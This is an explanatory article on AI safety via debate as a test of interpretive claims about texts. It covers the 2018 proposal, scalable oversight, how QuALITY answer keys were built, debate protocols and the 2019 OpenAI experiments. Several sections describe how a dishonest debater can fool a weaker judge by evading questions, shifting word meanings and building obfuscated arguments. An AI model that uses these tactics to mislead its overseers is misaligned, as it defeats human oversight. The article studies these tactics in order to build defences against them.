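# Debate between two players before a judge as a test of claims about what a text means

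## What a debate about a text is and why it was proposed

In a debate about a text, two players who have read it argue before a judge who usually has not. One defends a statement about what the text means and the other attacks it. The judge reads their speeches, including any lines they quote from the text, and decides which side is right. People or language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can fill any of the three roles. The method comes from AI safety research on whether a person can supervise a machine that knows more than the person does. Researchers found stories convenient for testing it.

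### An invented example

Four sentences from an imaginary story are enough to show how it goes:

> The postman had passed at ten without stopping. At noon Marta sat down by her mother's bed and unfolded Josef's letter. "He has found work at the harbour," she read out, "and he asks after your cough." Then she folded the page along creases worn soft as cloth and put it back behind the clock.

The claim is that Marta is passing off an old letter as a new one. The first player argues for it and quotes "creases that had gone soft as cloth". Paper gets like that after weeks of folding, the player says, so the letter cannot have come that day. The second player argues against the claim and quotes "The postman had been at ten". This player says the letter came two hours before Marta sat down to read, and that thin paper softens quickly. The judge, who has not seen the passage, now has two genuine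 quotations that support opposite conclusions. The first player replies by quoting the end of the postman sentence, which adds that he "had not stopped". The second player has no good answer, and the judge finds for the first.

The statement about Marta is an interpretive claim, meaning a reader has to infer it and cannot look it up. The two positions on it are the competing readings. The speeches and quotations make up the transcript, and this judge sees only the transcript, not the text. In many experiments, software checks each quotation against the text, so a player can leave words out but cannot pass off invented ones as genuine. Afterwards, the experimenters compare the judge's verdict with an answer key, which is the verdict they treat as correct. Judge accuracy is the share of debates in which the two verdicts match.

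The first player's reply refuted the second player's evidence but did not prove the claim. Marta's mother may know the letter by heart and ask for it every noon, in which case Marta isn't deceiving anyone. A sharper second player would have argued that, and the judge might well have agreed. The verdict depended on which arguments the players thought of, as well as on the passage.

### The 2018 proposal

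Irving, Christiano and Amodei, all then at OpenAI, proposed the game in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way to train AI systems. One established way to train a system is to have people compare its outputs and reward the ones they prefer, but this stops working when the task is too complicated for people to judge. Irving recalls in Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth* that debate began as a variant of Christiano's work on splitting hard questions into easier ones.

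In the simplest version, both players see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and a human judge picks the winner, perhaps after being told to choose whoever "said the most useful true thing". The paper's example is a question about where to go on vacation. Alice proposes Alaska, and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited service takes only two weeks. On each turn, a player brings up the one fact that would overturn the judge's current opinion, so the judge never sees a full list of either place's merits. The exchange ends when a player has nothing left to say that would change the judge's opinion.

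The game is zero-sum, so one player's gain is the other's loss. If *p* is the probability that the judge picks Alice, she tries to raise *p* and Bob tries to raise 1 − *p*. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, write the payoffs as *u*₂ = −*u*₁. A player therefore gains as much from damaging the opponent's case as from supporting their own, and misses a chance to win by ignoring a flaw they notice in the opponent's argument. Irving and colleagues also considered rewarding both players whenever both are honest. They rejected the idea because nobody has a definition of honesty that could be used to assign the rewards, so the players could agree on the same false story and both be rewarded.

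Zero-sum payoffs give players a reason to attack each other's arguments, but they do not ensure that the attacks are fair. The players compete for the judge's approval, so a player can gain by attacking a sound argument if the judge cannot tell that it is sound. The proposal therefore also depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If that holds, they hope that honesty is the best strategy for both sides, meaning that at every Nash equilibrium (a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone) both players try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can.

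In the 2018 design, the players choose what to argue and may agree with each other, so the rules don't require either to lie. In most experiments on texts, the experimenters instead give one player the wrong answer to defend, as Irving and colleagues also did in their own experiments. Irving and colleagues reasoned that if an honest player beats any liar, honesty is the winning strategy, and a system trained to win would end up honest. An experiment with assigned sides can test whether honesty wins, but not whether training a system to win would make it honest.

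### A conjecture about judges

The 2018 paper does contain a theorem, and it is easy to read too much into it. The theorem replaces the human judge with an algorithm *H* that runs in polynomial time (its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length) and makes no mistakes. Suppose that Alice makes one statement *x* about a question *q*, and Bob makes one reply *y*. Alice can win if and only if

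∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1,

that is, if she has some statement that survives every possible reply. Each further turn adds another "there exists" or "for all". If the number of turns may grow polynomially with the length of the question, perfect play can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Without an opponent, the same judge checking a single answer reaches only the class NP, which computer scientists believe to be much smaller.

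The paper's example of counting primes shows how debate can expose a false claim. Alice says how many primes there are below some enormous number and how many of them lie in the lower half of the range. If her total is false, her count for at least one half is also false, and Bob picks a half with a false count. She splits that half again, he picks again, and they continue until they reach a single number. Her claim about that number is also false, and even a weak judge can test it.

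Readings of a story can rarely be broken down this way. No single line in the story settles whether Marta is deceiving her mother, because the answer depends on the creases, the clock, the postman and what the rest of the story shows about her as a daughter. Irving and colleagues share this worry, since a debate follows one line of evidence and many judgements have to combine several. They suggest letting one player summarise the evidence and the other challenge any part of the summary, but they are unsure that this works in general. They describe the complexity results as "analogies only".

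In Kovařík and Carey's simplified model, players can only reveal true facts and the judge updates perfectly on each one. If the answer depends on at most *N* facts and each player has *N* turns, the judge is guaranteed to reach the right answer, because either player can reveal every relevant fact alone. The guarantee doesn't hold with fewer turns, and a long story can easily contain more relevant passages than a transcript has room for.

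So the central claim is an empirical conjecture about how particular judges respond to particular arguments. It drew doubts at once. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) questions whether it holds beyond easily checked facts, and whether people can judge players who are better than they are at persuasion and deception. Irving and colleagues themselves raise the problem of belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether its conclusion fits what one already thinks.

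The evidence since then varies with the judge and the material. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, had language models debate questions about science fiction stories. They found that a model was more persuasive when it defended the correct answer, which directly supports the conjecture for one kind of text. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran debates on little-known scientific and technological developments. Human judges became more accurate, while most of the weaker language models showed no comparable gain and some got worse. Those debates involved no hidden text with checkable quotations, so they do not overturn the earlier finding, but they make it hard to treat the conjecture as simply true or false.

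### Scalable oversight, and why researchers turned to stories

Debate is one of several candidate methods for scalable oversight. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines scalable oversight as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) explains that without it, if the people giving feedback cannot tell true outputs from false ones, training produces models that merely sound truthful. Oversight methods are difficult to test because the experimenter needs a supervisor who lacks the expertise for the task, but also needs to know the right answer. Bowman and colleagues adopt a design called sandwiching, in which the model's ability lies between that of ordinary participants and that of experts. The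 participants must get reliable answers from the model without expert help, and experts mark the results only at the end.

Irving and colleagues had already replaced the player who "thinks better" with one who "knows more", which is easier to set up. Their test used pictures of handwritten digits. Two programs saw the whole picture, and the judge, an image classifier, saw only the pixels they revealed. Given six random pixels, the classifier named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When an honest player and a liar took turns choosing the six pixels, the honest player won 88.9% of the time if the liar had to name a false digit in advance. Without that commitment, the honest player won 74.4% of the time on average. Debates about texts usually include the commitment, because the experimenters fix the two answers before the debate starts.

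A long story can take the place of the hidden picture. The players have read it and the judge has not. Creating this difference in knowledge takes only the time needed to read the story, which the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* puts at 20 to 45 minutes for the stories in QuALITY, the question set that most of these experiments use. Michael and colleagues point out that the judge cannot work out the answer from general knowledge because the events are fictional. Careful readers can also agree on an answer beforehand, which gives the experimenters an answer key.

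The substitute has limits. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, call the restriction on the judge artificial, since future systems will probably exceed people in reasoning as well as in what they have read. This matters for interpretive claims because a quotation is enough to help a judge who has never seen the line about the postman, but a judge who has read the line and missed its point needs an explanation. Success at supplying quotations is weak evidence that players can supply explanations. The useful length of such a debate is also limited because, according to the talk, players who keep quoting will eventually have quoted the whole story, and the judge can then read it and ignore them.

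### What debate is compared with

Judge accuracy in debates means little by itself, so experimenters also score judges under other conditions.

| Condition | What the judge gets | Other names |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Arguments and quotations from two players on opposite sides | |
| Consultancy | Arguments and quotations from one adviser, who has the right answer to defend in half the sessions and the wrong one in the other half; the judge can ask questions | |
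| No-help baseline | The question and the possible answers | "naive" judge (Khan and colleagues); "QA without article" (Kenton and colleagues) |
| Full-text judge | The question, the possible answers and the whole text, with no players | "expert" judge (Khan and colleagues); "QA with article" (Kenton and colleagues) |

The no-help baseline is the accuracy a judge reaches by guessing. With two possible answers it should be about 50%, but it can be higher if a question's wording gives the answer away or if the story was in a language model's training data. Only accuracy above this baseline can count as help from the debate. Carro and colleagues make the same comparison by asking each judge for an answer before and after the debate, which also lets them count the judges who switched from a correct answer to a wrong one.

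Comparing debate with consultancy, in which the judge hears from only one player, shows what the opponent adds. Michael and colleagues, who introduced consultancy, doubled the adviser's length limits so that the judge received as much argument and quotation per round as in a debate. In the Marta case, a judge who heard only the second player would have had a genuine quotation about the postman and no reason to suspect that the sentence went on. The judge could have asked about the rest of the sentence, but only if they had thought to do so.

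A win over consultancy may prove little, because the adviser is assigned the wrong answer half the time. Suppose the judge accepts the adviser's answer with probability *a* when it is right and *b* when it is wrong. The judge's accuracy is then ½*a* + ½(1 − *b*). A judge who accepts every answer has *a* = *b* = 1 and scores 50%. If the adviser instead chose its own answer and was right nine times in ten, the same judge would score 90%. Michael and colleagues intended the even split as a worst case, and Kenton and colleagues concede that it probably makes consultancy a weak baseline. Kenton and colleagues also test open consultancy, in which the adviser picks the answer, to see how far a method would amplify mistakes that a model already makes. This is closer to everyday use of a chatbot, where, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes, a person is often deciding whether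 to accept one model's answer.

*Confirmation bias* (2025) mentions a tougher baseline for debate, double consultancy, which was the strongest in the experiments that introduced it. The judge hears an adviser for each answer, but the advisers do not respond to each other. If debate does better than double consultancy, the improvement comes from rebuttal, because the judge hears both sides under both methods.

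The full-text judge's accuracy is roughly the best one could expect, and debate has to close the gap between it and the no-help baseline. Kenton and colleagues say that strong evidence for debate would be accuracy well above the no-help baseline, or even level with the full-text judge. For human judges, the upper mark can be an approximation. Khan and colleagues did not test human judges with the full text, and instead used the accuracy of the readers who had checked the question set.

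## How the claim is framed and how the right answer is fixed

Before a debate starts, the experimenters must decide exactly what the players will disagree about and which verdict will count as correct. Both decisions affect judge accuracy, however well the players argue.

### Claims that a sentence settles

A reader of the story about Marta can check in the text that the postman passed at ten, but can only infer that she is passing off an old letter as a new one. As a practical test, a claim is interpretive if two people looking at the same sentences could still disagree about it.

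The question set QuALITY contains both sorts of claim. Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021), in *QuALITY*, give these examples among others:

| What the question asks about | Question | What the reader has to do |
|---|---|---|
| A stated fact | What city is Temple-Tracy in? | Find where the text names the city |
| A character's motive | Why does Joseph lie about the water supply? | Work out what Joseph wants or fears |
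| Irony | What is ironic about Earth's customer service policy? | Notice a mismatch that nobody points out |
| An author's message | What point is being made by comparing Fight Club to the UFC? | Infer the writer's view from the comparison |

The wording of a question isn't enough to show whether answering it takes interpretation or only looking up a line. One line of the Marta story answers the question of whether Josef has found work at the harbour, but Marta is reading it aloud from a letter that may be weeks old, and she could be making it up, so it settles the matter only for a reader who trusts her. "What is Russell's greatest fear?", another QuALITY question, sounds interpretive, but a reader could answer it by looking up a line if the narrator names the fear outright.

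### One claim or two readings

Suppose the debate is about the single claim that Marta is deceiving her mother, with one player arguing for it and one against. The player against it can win just by attacking the claim, without explaining what is really going on. They can suggest that the letter came that morning, and also that the mother has known it by heart for weeks. These suggestions contradict each other, but either would defeat the claim.

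The alternative is to give each player their own reading. One might argue that Marta is deceiving her mother, and the other that both women know the letter is old. Each player then has to explain the creases and the clock, and a player who only attacks the other's reading leaves their own undefended.

The choice between these framings can reverse a verdict even if the judge's opinion of the text stays the same. Suppose the judge thinks there is a 40% chance of deception, a 30% chance that a letter came that day, and a 30% chance that the mother knows the letter by heart. Deception loses by 60 to 40 in a debate about that single claim, but it wins by 40 to 30 in a debate against either of the other readings alone.

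A verdict against a single claim is also harder to interpret, because it can mean that the text contradicts the claim or only that the text does not support it. The experimenters have to tell the judge beforehand whether lack of support is enough to reject the claim.

Most debates on QuALITY questions use two rival answers. A debater can still win by attacking, because a judge who knows that one of the two answers is correct can accept one just because the other has been discredited. More seriously, both answers may be wrong. If Marta's mother knows the letter by heart, a judge who has to choose between "Marta is deceiving her" and "the letter came that day" will be wrong either way.

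Both answers in a debate may also be good. *From annotation to reasoning* (Hershcovich, Conroy and Bjerring-Hansen, 2026) discusses Karen Blixen's story "The Supper at Elsinore", in which elderly Madam Bæk reaches Copenhagen after a hard winter journey and the narrator compares her arrival to entering the "new Jerusalem". In one reading, the image of heaven is connected with her failing health and approaching death. In another, the image is gently comic because it suggests her inspecting heaven as practically as she inspects the city. Both readings can be right, so two players assigned to defend them against each other would have to invent a conflict.

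Hershcovich and colleagues propose that experts evaluating interpretations divide probabilities among readings only when the readings exclude one another, and otherwise grade each reading separately. Debates could adopt the same rule. If the judge's two probabilities must add up to 100%, a judge who finds both readings excellent and a judge who finds both worthless will each report 50–50. Separate grades would distinguish these cases and would also let a judge call a reading well supported while preferring another, which Hershcovich and colleagues say literary scholars do routinely. They add that nobody has yet established whether such judgements are reliable enough for evaluating models.

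### How QuALITY was built

An experiment with two rival answers needs questions that already have a right answer and plausible wrong ones. QuALITY's questions come with both, which is partly why it is popular.

Pang and colleagues collected 381 texts, averaging about 5,200 tokens (words or pieces of words). Of these, 285 were stories, mostly science fiction, from Project Gutenberg, an online library of free books. The rest were articles from the magazine Slate and other non-fiction. The researchers limited the texts to 6,000 words, which cut short about 40% of the Gutenberg texts. For those stories, the answer key records what readers could conclude without the ending, so a motive the author reveals on the last page would not count.

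They then hired 22 freelance writers, half of whom had taught English or literature at a high school or college. These writers read the whole text, whereas earlier researchers had saved money by having people write questions from summaries. Two writers worked on each text, and each wrote ten questions with four possible answers. The suggested topics included characters' feelings and motives, the lesson of a passage, and what would have happened if a character had chosen differently. A writer earned a bonus for each question that careful readers answered as the writer intended and found unambiguous, but that most hurried readers got wrong.

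First, five people read each question and its four answers. They then had 40 seconds to skim the text or search it for keywords, and five more seconds to choose an answer. If most of them chose wrongly, the question could go into the hard subset.

Three or five other readers, depending on the question, read the whole text with no time limit and answered. They also recorded whether one answer was clearly the best, how much of the text a person would need to read to answer the question, and which wrong answer was most tempting.

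The majority answer became the key. The researchers dropped a question if no answer had a majority or if most readers called it ambiguous or unanswerable. That left 6,737 of the 7,620 questions, including 3,360 in the hard subset. The key differed from the writer's own answer for about 4% of the original 7,620.

To see how well people could do, the researchers gave 367 of the finished questions to new readers, three per question. The majority answer matched the key on 93.5% of questions overall, 97.0% of the easy ones and 89.1% of the hard ones. On roughly one hard question in nine, a second group of careful readers did not reach the first group's answer, and the figures don't show which group was right.

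Some of the agreement may come from how the researchers ran the checks. They paid untimed readers a bonus for each question where both their answer and their clarity rating matched the majority. That rewards careful reading, but it also rewards guessing what other people will say. When a reader disagreed with the writers on at least 40% of the questions about a text, the researchers usually replaced that reader's answers with someone else's. This is a sensible precaution against carelessness, although it could also remove the answers of a careful reader with an unusual view of the story.

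### How much of QuALITY is interpretive

Pang and colleagues sorted a random sample of 500 questions by the reasoning they seemed to need. They put 27.8% under "symbolism/interpretation", meaning that the reader has to go beyond what the story states or identify something like a theme. Another 33.2% asked for the best description of something, and 31.2% asked for a reason. The categories overlap, so the percentages can't be added.

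More than 27.8% of the questions are probably interpretive in the broader sense that matters for debate. Many of the description questions are about feelings, and many of the reason questions are about motives, including the one about Joseph's lie. Questions about places, numbers, objects and lengths of time are rare, at 2.4% or less each. But the researchers sorted the questions without reading the full texts, and a question that looks interpretive may have an answer that the narrator states.

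The hard subset isn't much more interpretive than the rest. In the sample, 76 of 251 hard questions (30%) and 63 of 249 easy ones (25%) were in the interpretation category, a gap that could easily be chance. The time limit selects questions whose answers are hard to find quickly, which can include questions about obscure facts. Five of the sampled hard questions asked for a number.

Michael and colleagues wanted to avoid debates that a player could end with a single quotation, so they kept only hard questions that the untimed readers said needed more than one or two sentences of context. But the readers barely agreed about how much context a question needed. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, had a median of 0.12 for these ratings, compared with 0.71 for the answers themselves. Judge accuracy on these questions therefore reflects an unknown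 mix of interpretive claims and well-hidden facts.

### From four answers to two

A QuALITY question has four answers and a debate has two players, so the experimenters must drop two of the wrong answers. Michael and colleagues kept the correct answer and the "best distractor", the wrong answer that untimed readers found most tempting, as did Khan and colleagues.

An example from Pang and colleagues shows why this choice matters. The question is how Sara feels about a Chevrolet advertisement, and the correct answer is that she regrets reacting before she had watched all of it. The wrong answers include that she is upset because the advertisement glorifies the military and that she sees it as a last chance to bond with her father. A player whose wrong answer matched Sara's hasty first reaction could support it with genuine quotations, and the judge would need to learn that she later changed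 her mind. A player whose answer had no support in the article would have much less to quote.

If the wrong answer is too weak, the debate tests very little, because the player defending it may give up and the judge will then reach the right verdict without having to weigh any arguments. Khan and colleagues found that language models often conceded when they had to defend a wrong answer. Using the best distractor as the wrong answer reduced the problem, because the story was then often ambiguous enough for the model to keep arguing.

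Weak wrong answers can also reveal the right one before the debate starts. In 2021, Pang and colleagues tested DeBERTaV3-large, a language model trained on similar questions. It chose the correct answer 43.3% of the time from the questions and answers alone, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among four answers.

A very strong wrong answer may be as defensible as the correct one. Choosing the most tempting wrong answer makes the debate more worthwhile, but it also makes it more likely that the answer key is wrong or arbitrary. The choice also depends partly on chance, because untimed readers agreed only weakly about which wrong answer was the most tempting (median alpha of 0.21).

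Khan and colleagues also point out that some answers are easier to defend than others, so when they compare two players, they have them swap sides and average the results. This makes the comparison fairer, but it cannot show what judge accuracy would have been with a different wrong answer.

Readers who called a question unambiguous were saying that one of the four answers was "the most correct" compared with the others, but the best of four answers can still be false. The answer key is therefore good enough for a debate between two of those answers, but not for one in which players argue for and against the best answer as a single claim.

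### Other sources of an answer key

Instead of using readers' votes as the answer key, an experimenter can ask an expert who has seen the whole text how confident they are in each reading. For a film review, the expert might be 80% sure that the critic liked the film, and the experimenter could score judges on how close they come to 80%. This kind of key can record doubt, but it also makes the expert's mistakes the standard, so a debate that leads the judge to a better view than the expert's will count as a failure.

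With a detective story, the experimenter can hold back the final chapter and use the author's solution as the right answer. Nobody has to vote, since the author decides who committed the murder. But an author can choose a culprit whom the clues don't point to, and then a judge who reasoned well from the clues is marked wrong. The solution may also have been in a language model's training data.

For contracts, the answer key can come from lawyers who have recorded what each clause permits or requires. Lawyers know conventions that ordinary readers don't, but another lawyer or a court might read the same clause differently.

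### What wrong keys do to the score

If 5% of the keys are wrong, a judge who gets every question right will score 95%. For less than perfect judges the effect is smaller, because a judge who makes a mistake on a question with a wrong key gets credit for it. Suppose there are two possible answers, a share *e* of the keys is wrong, and the judge is no more or less likely to make a mistake on those questions than on others. If the judge's true accuracy is *a*, the measured accuracy is

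*m* = *a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e* = *e* + *a*(1 − 2*e*).

| True accuracy | Measured, 5% of keys wrong | Measured, 10% of keys wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | 90% |
| 90% | 86% | 82% |
| 80% | 77% | 74% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |

Such errors shrink the measured difference between two methods but do not change which one is ahead. If 5% of the keys are wrong, a true lead of 10 percentage points shows up as 9.

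Michael and colleagues estimated the extent of the problem in their own data by asking players, after each debate, how correct the official answer was. The players called it totally ambiguous 10% of the time and more wrong than right another 3% of the time, even though the researchers had already discarded every question on which any untimed reader disagreed with the key. Counting an ambiguous answer as half right, the researchers estimated that a judge could expect at most about 92.5% accuracy.

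In the debates between people run by Michael and colleagues, judges matched the key 84% of the time, compared with 74% in consultancy. If 7.5% of the keys are in effect wrong, the formula gives true accuracies of 90% and about 78%, so the advantage of debate grows from 10 points to nearly 12. The correction is rough, since it relies on ratings from players, some of whom had just spent a debate defending the other answer. Michael and colleagues also note that the real ceiling on agreement with the key may be higher, because people may have been able to guess the official answer even when they thought it was wrong.

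The assumption that the judge's mistakes are unrelated to wrong keys is harder to defend. Keys are often wrong because most readers misread a passage, and a judge can misread it in the same way. Suppose five of 100 questions have wrong keys, and two methods each lead the judge to the right answer on 90 of the other 95. With the first method, the judge repeats the readers' mistake on all five bad questions, and so is right 90 times but scores 95. With the second, a player points out what the readers missed, so the judge is right 95 times but scores 90, which makes the better method look worse. This is a particular risk for debate, since its purpose is to bring up evidence that a first reading overlooks.

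A judge can also score well by reasoning about the answer key instead of the story. Michael and colleagues told their judges to work out which answer the question writer had marked as correct, and explained to everyone how the questions had been produced. They acknowledge that when a question is ambiguous or faulty, this makes the debate about what the question writer had in mind. A judge in the Marta case might reason that nobody would write a question about the letter unless something about it was odd, and choose deception without weighing the creases. When someone uses debate to understand a real document, there is no question writer, so the right answer to an ambiguous question depends on why that person is asking. The players would have to know or find out that reason.

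## The rules for the players and the judge

Once the experimenters have a question, two answers and a key, they have to decide how the debate itself will run. Michael and colleagues tried several formats in pilot debates between people and explained why they kept the one they did, so their protocol is a good one to follow from start to finish:

1. Each player gets one of the two answers at random.
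2. The judge reads the question and the answers and says how likely each answer seems.
3. Both players write an opening speech without seeing the other's.
4. The judge comments, asks questions and gives new probabilities, which the players can see.
5. One player replies, and then the other, who has read that reply.
6. Steps 4 and 5 repeat until the judge uses a turn to end the debate. The judge's last probabilities are the verdict.

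### Assigned or chosen sides

Assigning the answers guarantees that one player defends the wrong one, but an AI system in everyday use would pick its own. Kenton and colleagues approximate this with "open debate", in which one player, the protagonist, defends the answer that the same model gives when asked the question directly, and the opponent defends the other answer. They reused their assigned debates for this and counted as the protagonist whichever player had been given the model's own answer, so the players never chose what to defend. On questions about a text, the model's own answer was right 88% of the time.

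Kenton and colleagues suggest that a future version could let both players choose which answer to defend, even if they choose the same one. The experimenters would then have to decide how to interpret agreement. Two copies of one model will often make the same mistake, and if both defend it, neither will point it out.

Assigned sides cause a different problem when the players are language models, because their training to be truthful can lead both to argue for the same position in different words. Carro and colleagues therefore required each player to keep to one general position throughout. Such a rule would also stop the player who denies Marta's deception from offering explanations that contradict each other.

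### Simultaneous or sequential turns

Michael and colleagues had the players give their opening speeches simultaneously for two reasons. If one player went first, that player's framing of the question could shape the whole debate. And if the player with the wrong answer went second, they could build their story around what the opponent had already said. With simultaneous speeches, that player has to come up with a convincing account on their own. The researchers switched to sequential turns for the replies, so that each speech would answer the one before it and the judge could follow the argument.

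With sequential turns, the second speaker can end on a claim that the opponent has no chance to answer, and with simultaneous turns both players can. Carro and colleagues used simultaneous turns throughout because earlier experiments had found that judges favoured the second speaker. Kenton and colleagues tried both formats with language models and found no significant difference in judge accuracy.

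Timing can also reveal which player has the wrong answer. That player often took longer to write, so Michael and colleagues showed the judge the two replies only when both were ready.

Even speeches that the players write at the same time have to be shown in some order, and language-model judges often favour one position. Khan and colleagues recommended judging each question twice, with the order swapped. When Kenton and colleagues tried this, average accuracy stayed about the same and the bias remained, so they think it is enough to randomise the order. Some precaution is still necessary, because always putting the correct answer first would inflate the measured accuracy of any judge that favours the first position. Kenton and colleagues report that Khan and colleagues did this in their single-order tests.

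### Length limits and the judge's questions

Michael and colleagues allowed 750 characters per speech, of which up to 250 could be verified quotations. In the pilots, players did not always fill longer speeches, and shorter ones sometimes left no room for a complete argument. The stories averaged 27,700 characters, so two players quoting the maximum would show the judge 1.8% of a story per round. Carro and colleagues gave each player three speeches of up to 100 words, to keep human judges' attention.

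If the number of rounds is fixed, a player knows which speech is last and can save a doubtful claim for it. Michael and colleagues let the judge end the debate, so players always have to expect another reply.

They also tried leaving the judge out until the end, with the players arguing until both agreed to stop. Those debates often ended too early because the player with the right answer thought the case was clearer than it was. Players could not tell which points the judge had accepted, so they repeated them, and nobody corrected the judges' basic misunderstandings. A judge who may ask questions can deal with these problems. In the Marta debate, the judge might ask whether the mother can see the creases for herself, which the players may not have thought to mention.

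When the judge states probabilities during the debate, both players learn which arguments are working. This helps the player with the right answer clear up confusion, but the opponent also learns which misleading argument to repeat. Kenton and colleagues left out the judge's questions because Khan and colleagues had found no benefit from them.

A judge who decides when the debate ends can also end it too soon. Michael and colleagues suggest requiring one more round after the opening speeches and whenever the judge changes their mind, so that a player can answer whatever caused the change.

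### The 2019 experiments at OpenAI

These rules still let a player dodge a difficult question. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes how a team at OpenAI looked for rules under which a dishonest player would almost always lose. The team did this work in the second half of 2019, with people playing every role.

At first the players took turns writing up to 350 characters of free text, and crowd workers read the transcripts and picked an answer, but the workers rushed. The team then brought in more careful judges, who could question the players and spent about an hour on a debate, but the results were still unreliable. So the team stopped looking for small improvements over a baseline and aimed for judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time, after at most ten minutes. They reasoned that debate could be trusted only if honesty had a clear and systematic advantage.

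The team tried questions about texts, with a judge who saw only short quotations, but settled on short physics puzzles from the book *Thinking Physics*. One is about what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. The team preferred these puzzles partly because their concepts are unfamiliar and confusing to the judge. The work is therefore relevant to interpretive claims, since a judge can also read a line and miss its point, but none of the examples below involved a text.

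#### Evasion and recursion

In the free debates, the dishonest player could often avoid committing to a definite position. In one exchange, the honest player asked whether the water level would still stay the same if an iceberg had frozen unevenly. The opponent pretended not to understand, then asked an unrelated question to take control of the discussion. Some dishonest players broke the problem down in a misleading way and then said only true things about the parts. Someone defending a poor reading of a story can do the same with genuine quotations.

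The team's answer was recursion, which means making one disputed point the whole topic of the next round. The rules were:

- Both players simultaneously support their side with two to four claims. The whole argument, including the statement it supports, may take up to 250 characters.
- Each player then has 250 characters for objections to the other's argument.
- A player may concede an objection or challenge it.
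- One challenged objection becomes the topic of the next round. The team had not settled how to choose it, so they let the dishonest player choose, to make the test harder.
- The debate ends when no challenged objection is left or when it reaches a limit on the number of rounds. The judge's view of the final round decides the whole debate.

Suppose one player claims that Marta's letter is old and that her mother believes it is new. The opponent objects that nothing shows what the mother believes, and the first player challenges the objection. The next round is then only about the mother's belief. Neither player can switch to arguing about the postman, but it also becomes harder for the judge to see how the evidence fits together.

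Barnes and Christiano describe later changes to these rules in *Debate update*. In each round, they added a question about which answer the round's claims support, so that a player could attack true claims that gave a false impression. They also made players give up a small part of their score to choose the next topic, because a dishonest player could otherwise return to the same question indefinitely.

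#### Shifting meanings and cross-examination

In recursive debates, a dishonest player could also change a term's meaning from one round to the next, because nobody can define a term very precisely in 250 characters.

One player argued that when the air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement (the amount of water it pushes aside) increases, so the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but this does not cause a spill. If it means the ice and the air together, an increase would cause a spill, but the displacement does not increase. The player could use whichever meaning suited the step under attack. The honest player could explain the trick, but doing so took up space, and judges did not reliably follow the explanation.

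Cross-examination makes a player commit to a meaning early. The opponent questions a copy of the player saved when the player made the original statement. The question and the answer can each be up to 200 characters. The copy has not seen the later rounds, so it cannot adapt its answer to them. The opponent may ask several times, perhaps ten, and show the judge the most useful answer. If the copies consistently answer that "the iceberg" means the ice alone, the opponent attacks the step from that meaning to the spilling water. If the copies contradict each other, it shows the judge the contradiction.

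Readings of stories offer similar opportunities. "Marta presents the letter as new" can mean that she reads it aloud as if it had just arrived, which the passage supports. It can also mean that she gets her mother to believe it has just arrived. That would be deception, but the passage doesn't show it. A copy from the first round would have to say which meaning was intended.

Language models are easy to copy but people are not, so Barnes and colleagues propose that human players go back to the original statement whenever an answer surprises the opponent and replay the debate from there. They also describe bringing in a teammate who has seen only the earlier rounds, but they had not tested this. In theory, cross-examination extends what debate can settle from PSPACE to NEXP, which computer scientists believe is a larger class. The team thought cross-examination also helped in practice, but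 this impression came from debates they held mostly among themselves.

### Arguments too large to check

Cross-examination did not help when neither player understood the argument well enough to find its flaw. Barnes had this problem while playing both sides of a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. She was fairly sure that, without friction, both jets had to travel equally far, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But the dishonest side could use Bernoulli's principle, which relates the speed of a fluid to its pressure, to argue that one jet would go further. She was confident that this argument was wrong but couldn't find the mistake.

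Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument. In their method for making one, a player defending a false answer picks a related sub-claim that has about a 50% chance of being true, then argues both that the sub-claim is true and that it implies the answer. One of these two statements must be false, but the player doesn't need to know which. The player then defends each statement the same way. In the logical version of the method, ten rounds of splitting produce 1,024 small claims, of which one is false. An opponent who has to guess which half to challenge each time has one chance in 1,024 of reaching the false claim.

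The judge cannot simply distrust long arguments, because honest ones may also be long and fail if a single step is wrong. In some of the honest arguments that Barnes and Christiano mapped out, the players' largest disagreement about any final claim was between roughly 100% and 96%, and the judge often needed to be at least 99% sure to side with the honest player. Barnes and Christiano had no solution to this problem.

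Obfuscated arguments may matter less when the text is short. Michael and colleagues did not find them to be a significant problem in debates about stories, where players could quote evidence and the judge could ask questions. Both players could also reread the whole story, which would be much harder with thousands of pages of contracts and correspondence.

### Prover-estimator debate

Under the recursive rules, an argument stands unless the opponent can find the flaw. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) reverses this burden. One player, the prover, gives an answer and breaks it into sub-claims. The other player, the estimator, only says how probable each sub-claim is. The prover then picks a sub-claim and says whether the estimate is too high or too low, and that sub-claim becomes the topic of the next round. In the last round, a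 person judges a small claim directly.

The prover gains in proportion to the estimator's error if it correctly says whether the estimate is too high or too low, and otherwise loses the same amount. Suppose a false argument has ten sub-claims, exactly one of which is false, and neither player knows which. The estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. Whichever sub-claim the prover picks is probably true, so the estimate is off by only 0.1. If the prover splits that sub-claim in the same way, the next error is about 0.01. The prover therefore gains almost nothing, even though the estimator never had to find the false sub-claim.

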